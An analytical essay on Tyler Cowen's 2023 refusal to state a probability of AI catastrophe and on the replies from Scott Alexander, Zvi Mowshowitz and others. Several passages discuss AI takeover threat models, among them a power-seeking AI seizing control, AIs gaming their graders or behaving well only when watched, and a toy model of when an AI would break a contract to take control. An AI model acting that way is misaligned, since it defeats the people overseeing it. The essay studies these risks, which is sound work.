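# Tyler Cowen's refusal to state a p(doom) and the replies to it

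## What Cowen argued in March 2023

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. At first, AI researchers and members of the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with how to reason well, used the phrase among themselves. According to the encyclopedia article *P(doom)*, it became prominent in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of AI's dangers. Extinction by AI is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

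Arguments about p(doom) mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Definitions vary; the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, sets the threshold at AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The usual argument for a high p(doom) is that people may fail to solve this problem before AI becomes too powerful to correct.

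Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution. On 27 March 2023, 13 days after GPT-4 came out, he published a post there titled *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, so "radical agnosticism" is the right response to predictions of doom, and society should go ahead with AI. Those who replied included Scott Alexander, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

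People were comparing p(doom) estimates when Cowen wrote. On 13 March Alexander had listed those then in circulation in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2% and the philosopher William MacAskill 3%. The median machine learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace gave 5 to 10%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano 10 to 20%, and the average person working on alignment about 30%. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave 35%. Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), gave 50%, though on what Alexander called a somewhat related question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the forum LessWrong and the best-known pessimist about AI, seemed to Alexander to be above 90%. Alexander's own figure was 33%, though he admitted that it moved around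 more than he could justify. People who had thought about the matter therefore differed by a factor of about 45, though they were not all answering quite the same question.

Yudkowsky also dislikes quoting a p(doom). In remarks collected as *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign, and complains that quoting it does not help people think calmly about the factual questions that should come first. Reluctance to quote a p(doom) is therefore not in itself a sign of optimism, and Cowen's reasons for it should be considered separately.

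### The argument of the post

Cowen begins by arguing that unless Americans remember the Second World War, or had to fight in Korea or Vietnam, they have lived their whole lives without truly radical technological change. Their country has also dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe. Cowen calls this a bubble "outside of history". He expects AI to bring radical technological change, and he thinks events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end that dominance and safety.

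Cowen's opening is mostly about psychology. He argues that people who have never lived through change on that scale have no feel for it, so they turn to stories that steady them. He calls these stories "copes", slang for beliefs people adopt because they make a situation bearable. He applies the word to nearly every response he had seen, including those from optimists, pessimists and "extreme pessimists" (his example is Yudkowsky).

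Cowen then turns to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He also associates it with the Wars of Religion and the bloody seventeenth century. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea of these effects, and nobody knew what fire or fossil fuels would bring when people began using them. Yet Cowen writes that anyone redoing history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat", and that going ahead with fire was good on net. He concludes that people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but that no one, including Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is good at predicting the medium- or long-term effects.

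These cases serve more as reminders than as evidence, because Cowen does not examine what anyone in the 1450s predicted or how well forecasters have done with other inventions. They are hard to dispute as reminders, and the claim he draws from them is broad because it covers the medium term. In the post with the list, Alexander asked readers to imagine AI matching human geniuses in the 2030s and AI capable of killing everyone in the 2040s. Those dates were ten to twenty-odd years away, roughly the range in which Cowen thinks foresight fails.

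Cowen next explains why intelligent people might still become confident of doom. Destruction is easier than creation, and easier to describe. Nobody can say in advance how firms, governments and habits will all adjust to the new technology and to one another, so a future in which life goes on is hard to describe, while a story about the end needs only one thing to go wrong. Somebody who starts from a blank slate and keeps arguing will therefore find the bad ending clearer and clearer and the good one harder to picture, and will mistake that clarity for knowledge. Cowen calls this "an illusion of predictability". He recommends listening to one's inner Hayekian, or perhaps Popperian. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered through a society, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, since it depends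 on discoveries not yet made. Cowen is especially wary of nine-part arguments resting on concepts first discussed on LessWrong eleven years earlier.

This part of Cowen's case is about the people who argue about AI. If he is right about them, we should discount confidence in doom that has grown through argument alone, but that doesn't settle how dangerous the technology is. He also offers no evidence that long deliberation makes people more pessimistic. Alexander doesn't fit that pattern well, since he has argued about the question at length and concluded that survival is more likely than not.

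Cowen replaces the scenarios with radical agnosticism. He argues that nobody can foresee the long-run results of AI, so all specific scenarios, including extinction, are "pretty unlikely". He calls AI catastrophe a "distant possibility", but says the same of every other imaginable future, so he thinks its being on a par with them should not impress anybody much. "Distant" presumably means improbable here, not just far off in time, since Cowen applies it to every future at once. Alexander's criticism starts with Cowen's inference that the scenarios are unlikely because nobody can foresee the results.

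Cowen ends the post by arguing for going ahead with AI. He says the old stability is ending whatever anyone decides about it, so people will face radical uncertainty anyway and may as well get some benefits in return. The benefits he lists include help against other existential risks and a somewhat longer period of American dominance.

Cowen's refusal to state a p(doom) is indirect. In the post, he declines to argue back "on their chosen terms" when people predict a high existential risk, but he never says that he won't give a number. He gives no figure and uses adjectives instead of percentages like those on Alexander's list. The adjectives are loose estimates. "Pretty unlikely" would be a strange way to describe Yudkowsky's 90% and a slightly strange way to describe 33%, but it fits 2% and one in a million equally well. A number would also have needed a defined event, and Cowen defines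 neither AGI nor existential risk in the post. The version that The Free Press, an online newspaper, reprinted in May, Cowen (2023), defines AGI in one line as AI so good that nobody could tell it from human intelligence.

Cowen's agnosticism also leans toward optimism. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad "considerably", though he grants that the absolute amount of bad disruption will be high. This is a long-run forecast, and he has just said that nobody can make one. He might answer that it rests on the general record of technology rather than on any particular scenario, which would fit the way he uses fire and the printing press. But he does not say so, and a reader could fairly ask why his own expectation is not another cope.

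On Marginal Revolution, Cowen supported constructive efforts on alignment, like those people make to improve any technology, and said he had funded some through Emergent Ventures.

### Where the view came from

Cowen had long written about unforeseeable consequences. His paper *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, published in the philosophy journal Utilitas in 2006, addresses an old objection to consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions primarily or solely by their consequences. The objection is that we know almost none of an action's consequences. If a man bends down to pick up a banana peel, he slightly changes the timing of later events, including the conception of his children. Different people are born, they marry differently, and after a few generations history has taken another path. Cowen wrote that if Hitler's great-great-grandfather had bent down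 to pick one more daisy, Europe today would be very different.

Cowen accepted the unpredictability but denied that it made consequences irrelevant. If a suicide bomber is about to set off a nuclear device in Manhattan, stopping the bomber will reshuffle future births and might produce another Hitler. But letting the bomb go off might do so too, and stopping it saves millions of people in the meantime. A large enough benefit is still a reason to act despite the uncertainty, though a small one may not be. The philosopher James Lenman had imagined commanders choosing between two D-Day beaches. They had no military reason to prefer either, but landing on one would break a dog's leg. Cowen agreed that the dog's injury seems too slight to settle a choice on which so much else depends. But if landing on one beach would instead kill a hundred civilians, he thought the commanders should clearly choose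 the other, even though they know no more about how the war will go. He called this position "big event consequentialism".

He also asked what it means to have no idea. On the view he called Bayesian, people always have an implicit probability, because there are odds at which they would take a bet and odds at which they would refuse. On the Knightian view, named after the economist Frank Knight, some events are so unlike others that nobody can assign them probabilities. Cowen did not choose between the two views. He argued that even Knightian uncertainty comes in degrees, and that in most real cases people have some slight idea about the consequences that matter most.

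One passage in the paper comes close to the 2023 post. Cowen asked readers to imagine that their view has a 2% chance of being right, that each rival view has 1.5%, and that error could bring civilisation to an early end. Their view would be the best available and almost certainly wrong, so he asked how arrogant they should be about it. Radical agnosticism is modest in the same way, because it treats every specific view as improbable, including the best one. But the paper's main thesis is that if a very large event is at stake and people have even a slight idea about it, their ignorance of everything else is no reason to ignore it. Someone worried about AI could quote the paper against the post.

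Cowen thought economic growth was the goal that stood out from the noise. He made that case in the book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) and discussed it with Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018). He argued that the well-being of people in the far future counts for as much as ours, and that growth compounds, so small differences in the rate become enormous. (An economy growing at 2% a year is about seven times its size after a century, and one growing at 3% is about nineteen times.) Cowen's rule was to maximise the sustainable rate of growth, which excludes growth that leads a civilisation to destroy itself. Earlier drafts of the book had contained much more on existential risk. He told Wiblin that he cut this material because other authors had covered the subject, and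 that he had never repudiated it. He also accepted that the argument for maximising growth would no longer hold if civilisation were likely to end quite soon. A high enough p(doom) would therefore matter a good deal to his theory.

AI hardly worried Cowen in 2018. He told Wiblin that the systems then succeeding were "very powerful cash registers". He said that most people should be "deeply agnostic" about genetic engineering but also somewhat worried, because if civilisation is on a tolerable course and an event possibly bigger than nuclear weapons is coming, there is probably more reason to worry than to cheer. In 2023 he was just as agnostic about AI, which he now saw as a technology of that size, but he leaned towards cheering.

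In December 2022, Cowen turned to AI itself in an online talk for the University of St Andrews, *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism*. He was gloomier about alignment there than in the post three months later. Aligning 97% of AI systems would be a phenomenal result, he argued, but if AI is powerful enough to destroy everything, the remaining 3% could still reproduce and take over. He did not think alignment would work, and he suspected that the people most absorbed in it had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about how it could do terrible things. He could even see a case for stopping AI altogether, if anyone had a magic wand to stop it everywhere. He gave a fairly specific account of how things might go wrong, though he soon afterwards declined to argue in such terms.

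Cowen was willing to put numbers on other catastrophes. On Conversations with Tyler he put the yearly risk of nuclear war below 1%, and the chance of two countries exchanging nuclear weapons within 30 years at "easily, say, 5 percent". He gave at least a 10% chance of a collapse within a thousand years into something like the world of the Mad Max films. When Wiblin asked whether humans or some successor species would still exist in a hundred years, Cowen called the chance of extinction "extremely small", but a world in which machines had replaced people might have counted as survival under that wording.

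In the St Andrews talk, Cowen described the yearly chance of a major nuclear war as really quite small, then asked his audience how many years must pass before a small risk comes true. If the risk is *p* in each year, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. His 5% over 30 years is about 0.17% a year, and at that constant rate the chance over a thousand years is about 82%. This is consistent with his statement in the talk that a major nuclear war, or its equivalent with later weapons, had "quite a good chance" of happening within a thousand years. He also said that nuclear war was a larger risk than AGI, and that he was at least fifty times more worried about nuclear war than some effective altruists he knew. The fifty is not a ratio of nuclear risk to AI risk, and he gave no probability for AI catastrophe in the interview or in the prepared part of the talk.

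## Does deep uncertainty make catastrophe unlikely?

Scott Alexander answered Cowen within three days, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. Alexander thought people had reasoned this way about advanced AI for years, assuming it was far off because nobody knew when it would arrive. Their uncertainty gave them no grounds for ruling out that it would arrive soon, and from 2017 AI progressed faster than most of them expected.

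Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33%, so he considered survival about twice as likely. He said he would still call the argument bad even if AI turned out to be the best thing that ever happened. He would normally have tried to rebut the best version of an opponent's case, but he had trouble working out what Cowen's was, so he offered three guesses and answered each.

### Getting from ignorance to safety

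Cowen might have been relying on a low base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases. On that reasoning, nothing has killed off humanity so far, so our estimate should stay close to zero without strong evidence. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and it would be odd to conclude that it was safe. We have no record of earlier starships, or of earlier machines that outthought people, from which to take a base rate.

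An estimate based on similar past events depends on which events count as similar. Alexander supposed that there had been a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, which gives a base rate of about 0%. He then supposed that a more intelligent species had arisen from a less intelligent one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*. By his account the new species wiped out its predecessor every time, which gives a base rate of about 100%. People on LessWrong call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

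Both records are weaker evidence than they seem. An invention that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so any list that survivors compile will include no such inventions, however dangerous inventions are. The successor species evolved over hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody built them. Some may have absorbed or outlasted their predecessors, so the fossils don't establish that the predecessors were "wiped out."

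The records are also short, but correcting for that makes little difference. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases, turns *s* occurrences in *n* trials into (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). No extinctions in a hundred inventions then gives 1/102, or about 1%, and twelve out of twelve gives 13/14, or about 93%. Giving the record of species a weight of one third and the record of inventions two thirds produces an estimate of about 32%. That is close to Alexander's own figure, which he reached another way. The estimate depends almost entirely on the weights, which depend on whether AI is more like a printing press or more like a new species. In his examples, Cowen groups AI with the printing press, but he gives no argument for doing so.

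Alexander's next guess was that Cowen was counting outcomes. If there are a hundred ways things could go and dying is only one of them, the chance of dying would be 1%. Alexander thought this was roughly what Cowen meant by calling extinction a distant possibility "just like every other future". He went back to the starship and listed some of the things the aliens might want. They might be scientists who have come to study us, or missionaries. They might need uranium, or be on their way to colonise Venus. With dozens of these on the list, "the aliens kill all humans" is one entry among many, and anyone inventive enough to double the list would halve the danger. That can't be right. It assumes that every entry is equally likely and equally detailed, and a list can always be padded. (One of Alexander's entries has the aliens delivering gingerbread cookies, as their religion requires every 555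 galactic years.)

The arithmetic is wrong even if we grant that the futures are equally likely. Suppose there are a hundred detailed futures, each with a probability of 1%. Cowen is then right that all specific scenarios are "pretty unlikely". But the probability of extinction is the sum over every future that ends in it, so it is 1% if one does and 30% if thirty do. Similarly, any particular hand of thirteen cards has a probability of about 1 in 635 billion, yet about 70% of hands contain at least one ace. We can't infer how many futures end badly from how unlikely each one is, and Cowen doesn't estimate that number.

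Alexander's last guess was that Cowen assigns zero probability to anything nobody has proved. He compared this with early 2020, when doctors found no study of whether the new coronavirus could spread between people and announced that there was no evidence it could, although they also had no evidence that it couldn't. Alexander thinks that people who can't prove something should still make a best guess, usually from base rates. For example, most substances don't cure cancer, so an untested drug probably doesn't. The general point is fair, but of Alexander's three guesses, this one is the least likely to describe Cowen, who explicitly says that the risk exists.

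Alexander also asked what number Cowen meant by "distant possibility", and suspected that he had none in mind. The phrase sounds modest because it implies that the risk isn't zero, but it also implies that readers needn't worry. Alexander complained that Cowen had not checked whether any one number would be both modest and low enough to justify not worrying.

### The 50% rule

Alexander then proposed that anybody who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a nonsense question that nobody can know anything about. By this rule, if Cowen's estimate is below 50%, it must rest on something besides uncertainty, and Alexander wanted to know what.

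This is a case of the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. An old problem with the rule is that the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. If the possibilities are that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, each gets 50%. If they are extinction, a collapse that people survive, a world much like today's, and a far better one, extinction gets 25%, although nobody has learned anything new. The rule can also produce probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose bloxors can be greeblic, frumious or plonk, but only one of these. Someone who applies the rule to each possibility separately, as either true or false, gives each 50%, for a total of 150%.

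Measuring the possibilities instead of counting them doesn't help, because the result depends on which quantity is measured. Suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every side length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides of 1 cm or less. Those same cubes have volumes of 1 cubic centimetre or less, out of a possible 8, so if every volume is equally likely, they make up only an eighth of the total.

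So the answer Alexander's rule gives depends on how somebody has divided up the possibilities, which is the same fault he had just found in counting what aliens might want. One of his readers made a similar objection, saying they knew nothing about whether aliens have green skin but would still put the probability well below 50%. Another replied that this isn't total uncertainty, because living things on Earth come in many colours. That reply saves the rule but leaves it applying to almost nothing. It wouldn't apply to AI, because nobody is as ignorant about AI as about bloxors.

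Alexander doesn't need the 50% rule, though, and he doesn't use it for his own estimate of 33%, which he attributes to having thought about the question a lot. He needs only the weaker claim that ignorance by itself can't justify a low probability. The rule's failure supports that claim, because if ignorance doesn't favour any particular way of dividing up the future, it can't justify calling catastrophe "distant" any more than it can justify 50%.

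### What Alexander left out, and Cowen's reply

Alexander quotes Cowen at length but leaves gaps. He omits five paragraphs of the Marginal Revolution post between the remark that the risk from AGI should not impress anybody much and "So we should take the plunge." In those paragraphs Cowen argues that the old stability is ending anyway, and his "So" follows from that argument. Without them, his conclusion seems to follow from uncertainty alone. Alexander also inserts his own words, "it'll be fine", between two quotations as if to finish Cowen's thought, but Cowen expected a good deal of bad disruption.

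Alexander also omits Cowen's paragraph on radical agnosticism. Cowen comes closest there to stating the inference Alexander accuses him of, and the paragraph is better evidence for the charge than much of what Alexander quotes.

Cowen therefore makes two arguments, and the charge of fallacy applies only to the first. He argues that because the future is unpredictable, extinction is a distant possibility, and Alexander is right that this doesn't follow. He also argues that because stability is ending, we should go ahead with AI, which could be good advice even if the risk were large.

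Cowen replied on 30 March, in *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He called himself a big fan of Alexander's but called the post a "gross misrepresentation". He wrote that Alexander had ignored the point that all this is happening anyway, and had not dealt with China or with the idea that people can't make AI much safer until they see more of it. He said Alexander had also failed to consider historical reasoning, Hayek, "the category of Knightian uncertainty", or the negative bias of long rationalist treatments. Cowen thought the people worried about AI needed to handle many more kinds of argument. He asked where the clergy, politicians and historians were among the signers of that week's open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

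Much of this is about whether to go ahead. Historical reasoning, Knightian uncertainty and negative bias do bear on how likely catastrophe is, but Cowen named them without saying what follows from them. He didn't say which of Alexander's three guesses was closest, or offer another version of the inference.

Alexander answered in a comment under his own post, going through Cowen's original almost paragraph by paragraph. He linked to both replies in *Open Thread 270* so that readers could judge whether he had misread Cowen. He said that his entire post had been about how to handle Knightian uncertainty, and asked for a more specific argument if Cowen had one. He said he knew many smart people who found the danger really concerning but saw a race with China and weren't sure what to do. He respected that view and wouldn't call it a fallacy. But he was annoyed to see Cowen give reasons why AI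 would be hard to stop "and then act like you've proven that the risk is low".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had already written his own reply to Cowen, thought Alexander and Cowen failed to communicate because they had read different things. Alexander's thinking rests on many LessWrong and related posts, and Cowen's on his own books, work in many other fields and what he knows of Washington. Each expected the other to have read more of what he himself relied on. Mowshowitz sympathised with Alexander, because the mood in Washington has little bearing on what a very capable machine would do once built.

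### When the path is uncertain but the end may not be

Alexander's objections show that uncertainty doesn't make catastrophe unlikely, but not that catastrophe is likely. Mowshowitz also tried to show that it is likely, and he wanted an argument that did not depend on predicting details.

He asked what happens by default when people create something that is smarter and faster than they are and can copy itself. He argued that somebody would give it a goal, since people were already writing software to turn GPT-4 into an agent, a program that picks its own steps towards an aim. In his view, the most reliable way to achieve most ambitious goals is to take control of whatever might interfere. A system able to do that would do it, and little that humans value would survive unless something went very right. He thought this conclusion was robust, meaning that it holds when most of the details change.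 He considered it much more than a "distant" possibility, though he did not claim 99% certainty.

Cowen gave fire as one example of a technology whose effects nobody could foresee. Mowshowitz replied that somebody might have predicted in outline that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, and come to dominate the Earth, at the expense of much that other animals value. That prediction is vague but correct, and it was never just one of thousands of remote scenarios.

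A sceptic can doubt several steps in the argument for catastrophe. Perhaps the most capable systems will remain tools that do a bounded job and stop. Perhaps no system will get far enough ahead of other systems, and of the institutions watching it, for taking control to be its best plan. The premise that the more intelligent party takes over is also doubtful. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that dolphins have not driven shrimp to extinction and monkeys have not wiped out lions. Another answered that intelligence has to pass a threshold first, as it did in humans. That may be so, but humans would then be the only example of what happens beyond the threshold.

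Mowshowitz also makes a weaker argument. He says that under true radical agnosticism, we should expect hardly any of the possible arrangements of matter, or possible minds, to suit us. This applies the principle of indifference again, but nobody picks from these possibilities at random. Developers train their systems on human writing and keep the versions that behave as they want. People who work on alignment disagree about whether this gets a system close enough to human values, and counting possible minds won't settle that disagreement.

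Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar case, though not in reply to Cowen. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a story of how an AI might destroy humanity. In *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, they concede much of Cowen's premise. They say that each choice they made in writing the story may seem plausible by itself, but that any particular path becomes very unlikely after only a few such choices. (Ten steps that are each 80% likely all happen about 11% of the time.) They deny that this makes the ending unlikely, because often "the outcome is more predictable than the pathway", as when many different paths lead to the same ending.

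People who defend Yudkowsky on this point have used the example of the Moon. Physics made it possible to predict that humans would one day send a probe there, long before anybody could say when, or what rockets would be able to do five years later. This is a good example of an endpoint being easier to predict than the route, but such a prediction requires settled knowledge that covers every route, as physics did for the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about AI requires that almost any superhuman system built with anything like present methods would have goals incompatible with human survival and be able to achieve them.

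Their reviewers deny that anyone knows this. Kraus (2025) makes the objection in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. If a conclusion requires three independent questions all to be resolved one way, and each has even odds, its probability is one in eight. That is far from certain, but higher than most people would call remote. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, describes "a daisy chain of thought experiments, unexamined premises", while the book describes many routes to the same outcome. Both descriptions could be accurate, because many scenarios may lead to the same outcome and still share a few premises. If one of those premises fails, all the scenarios fail together.

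Cowen could add that the apparent robustness may itself be an example of his "illusion of predictability." He could argue, following Hayek, that societies keep adjusting, so a path that seems to lead to disaster has ways out that the writer of a scenario doesn't see. That is a reason to lower one's estimate, but it is also a prediction about how well societies will adapt to AI. It assumes they will keep enough control to adapt, which Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky deny.

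### A range instead of a number

Cowen's mention of Knightian uncertainty points to a better defence than any of Alexander's three guesses. On this view, someone with very little evidence should hold a range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise probability, rather than a single number. Suppose an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is one third, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. The principle of indifference assigns one third to black as well, so it doesn't distinguish a known proportion from an unknown one, whereas a range does.

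Ranges are also a reply to the argument, which Cowen had discussed in 2006, that people's bets reveal their probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if some event happens. Somebody who puts the event at exactly 33% should buy the ticket for anything under 33 cents and sell it for anything over. Somebody whose range runs from 5% to 50% would pay at most 5 cents and sell for no less than 50. At prices in between, they would decline to trade, which is not irrational. A refusal to state a p(doom) can be an accurate report of this state of mind. Alexander's own state of mind may be similar. He had admitted that his 33% moved around more than he could justify, which suggests that he has a range and reports a point inside it.

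The agnosticism can't be too radical, however. If total ignorance means a range covering every probability between 0 and 1, no ordinary evidence will narrow it. Evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten raises each probability in the range, but the range still runs from just above 0 to just below 1. Cowen presumably doesn't want this, because he thinks people will learn how to make AI safer by watching it develop.

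A wide range is also hard to reconcile with the word "distant". If somebody's range for catastrophe runs from 1% to 60%, the risk might be remote or more likely than not, and an agnostic can't say which. To call it distant, Cowen would need the top of the range to be low as well, say 3%. That is a fairly strong opinion about AI, and thin evidence can't be the reason for it, because thin evidence makes ranges wide. He could instead say that only each specific scenario is distant, but then he would have no view about extinction as a whole and no basis for telling people that it shouldn't impress them.

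One of Alexander's readers noticed that Cowen's agnosticism is selective. Cowen treats AI as unpredictable, but seems sure that China will keep developing it if America stops and that no agreement is possible. He may well know more about governments than about AI, and he allowed in his 2006 paper that Knightian uncertainty comes in degrees. But if it does, the useful question about AI is how much people know, and Cowen doesn't address it in his post.

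## Does the case for doom need a formal, published model?

After defending his own argument in March, Cowen turned to the other side's in April and asked for a formal model of how AI would cause a catastrophe. A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions, in mathematics or code, from which anyone can derive the conclusions and check them. He had made the request three times by the end of May, asking for something slightly different each time.

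### What Cowen asked for

He began with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, who put his p(doom) above 80%. Hendrycks had written a paper arguing that natural selection will shape AI. Companies and armies compete, so they will keep and copy the systems that help them win, and Hendrycks expected those systems to replace people, deceive others and gain power. Among animals, selfish species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones, and he thought the same would be true of AIs.

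In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen wrote that he couldn't see why Hendrycks found the argument that natural selection favors AIs so forceful. Evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and he wanted one here that made two assumptions. The first was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did in preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AIs will evolve to please us, at least for a while. The second was that people can offer AIs incentive contracts, which economists use to study how to pay somebody whose effort you can't observe. If the AI doesn't mind risk, a good contract may get as much out of it as constant supervision would. If it dislikes risk, it will shirk somewhat, and if it shirks altogether, people may stop investing in it. Cowen called these ideas "super-basic" and found little of either in the paper. He closed by asking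 whether he could talk Hendrycks down to a p(doom) of 79%.

About a week later, Cowen wrote that he had asked GPT-4 whether there was a canonical refereed paper on AGI risk with a formal model, or at least a calibration (numbers chosen to fit known facts), showing that the risk is fairly high. He took its answer to mean that there wasn't, and said people who ought to know had told him the same. He linked to three papers he had looked at and said they did not come close to counting. He then asked what a young person should infer from the absence of such a paper, though he granted that it didn't make the claims wrong.

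In May he repeated the challenge on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the episode's description, which Cowen reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people worried about AI risk "need to make a more convincing case". *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a post on an effective altruism forum, quotes the relevant passages. Cowen said there are models for COVID and climate change that people can look at, like or dislike, and test against data. He said he could not find "a single model done" in some twenty years of serious talk about AGI and existential risk.

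Cowen was asking for explicit assumptions, peer review and testing against data, but an argument can have some of these without the others. A blog post can state all its assumptions in algebra, a peer-reviewed paper can be written entirely in prose, and a model can be both explicit and peer-reviewed long before there is any data to test it on.

I think Cowen can consistently recommend radical agnosticism about the future and still demand a model of it, if he means the demand as a test for people who claim to foresee it. Anyone who says 80% should be able to show how they got the number. But Cowen's "distant possibility" is an estimate too, and he had no model for it. One reader of the forum post objected that any mathematical model at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", a phrase from Hayek's complaint about economists who imitate the exact sciences. Cowen had advised the worriers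 to listen to their inner Hayekian, which would lead them to roughly the same objection to his request.

### AIs that please us

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich later made a much fuller version of Cowen's point about pleasing people. They start from the conditions for natural selection that Hendrycks had borrowed from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, some must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must inherit what made the difference. Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are minimal, and that processes that meet them can be Darwinian to different degrees. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. They copy improvements from rival systems, and they sometimes throw a design away and start again. This makes AI development closer to domestication than to life in the wild, and breeders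 can select for docility and obedience. Competition between AI companies may be ruthless, but if customers want obedient systems, it works against disobedient ones.

This is a good but incomplete answer to Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich agree with him that selection could make AIs very dangerous if they "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing among themselves. Their answer also leaves aside instrumental convergence, the usual name for Mowshowitz's point that taking control helps with most ambitious goals. That point would apply whether or not an AI had evolved.

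Another difficulty is that breeders select on what they can see. Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of training AI from human feedback, warned of this at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If so, Cowen was right that AIs would evolve to please us, but a model can please the grader without serving the user. A farmer soon finds out if a sheepdog bites the sheep, but an AI that can tell when somebody is grading it might behave well only then. Christiano's worry doesn't save Hendrycks's claim that selfishness wins, but it identifies a different way to reach a similar danger, and Cowen's assumption doesn't rule it out.

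A very small model shows what the assumption about contracts leaves open. Suppose an AI values keeping its contract at *w*. If it breaks away and tries to take control, it gets something it values at *V* with probability *q*, and otherwise gets nothing. An AI that doesn't mind risk will keep the contract as long as *w* is at least *q* × *V*. While *q* is close to zero, modest incentives are enough, and contracts with AIs look much like contracts with people. If *q* rises to one half, the contract has to be worth at least half as much to the AI as control would be. The model is useful for showing that *q* matters, but it can't be used to predict how large *q* will get, which is a large part of what Cowen and Hendrycks disagree about.

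### Six guesses multiplied together

Richard Ngo was the best-placed person to answer Cowen's April posts. He then worked on governance at OpenAI and had written one of the three papers Cowen dismissed. Cowen reposted his comment. Ngo agreed that the alignment community had not tried hard enough to make its arguments in formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk, a 2022 article in AI Magazine by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. They argue from stated assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with the way it receives its rewards. But Ngo doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to establish that power-seeking AI was a credible hypothesis, and he thought most people who found it credible would want it investigated whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%. That seems right as a case for research,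 but it is less help to Hendrycks, who had published a figure.

Others pointed Cowen to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, although it was another of the three papers he had already ruled out. Carlsmith divided the danger up to 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
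|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its strategic position and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
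| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the estimate of about 5% in 2021, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Raising both of the 40% steps to 57% is enough to double the product.

Carlsmith's assumptions are explicit, and a reader who disagrees can say which step is wrong. Cowen didn't explain in detail why this was not enough, but the reason is probably that the multiplication is the only mathematics in the estimate, and the inputs are Carlsmith's judgements, argued for in prose. When economists talk about a model, they usually mean one in which the behaviour of firms, governments and (here) AIs follows from what they want and what they can do. You would expect such a model to produce a figure like the 40%, which Carlsmith has to supply as an input. *Can we make sense of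 AI Doom?* (2023) mentions an earlier attempt with the same limitation, the blogger Rohit Krishnan's version of the Drake equation for AGI. The original equation estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying a string of uncertain factors.

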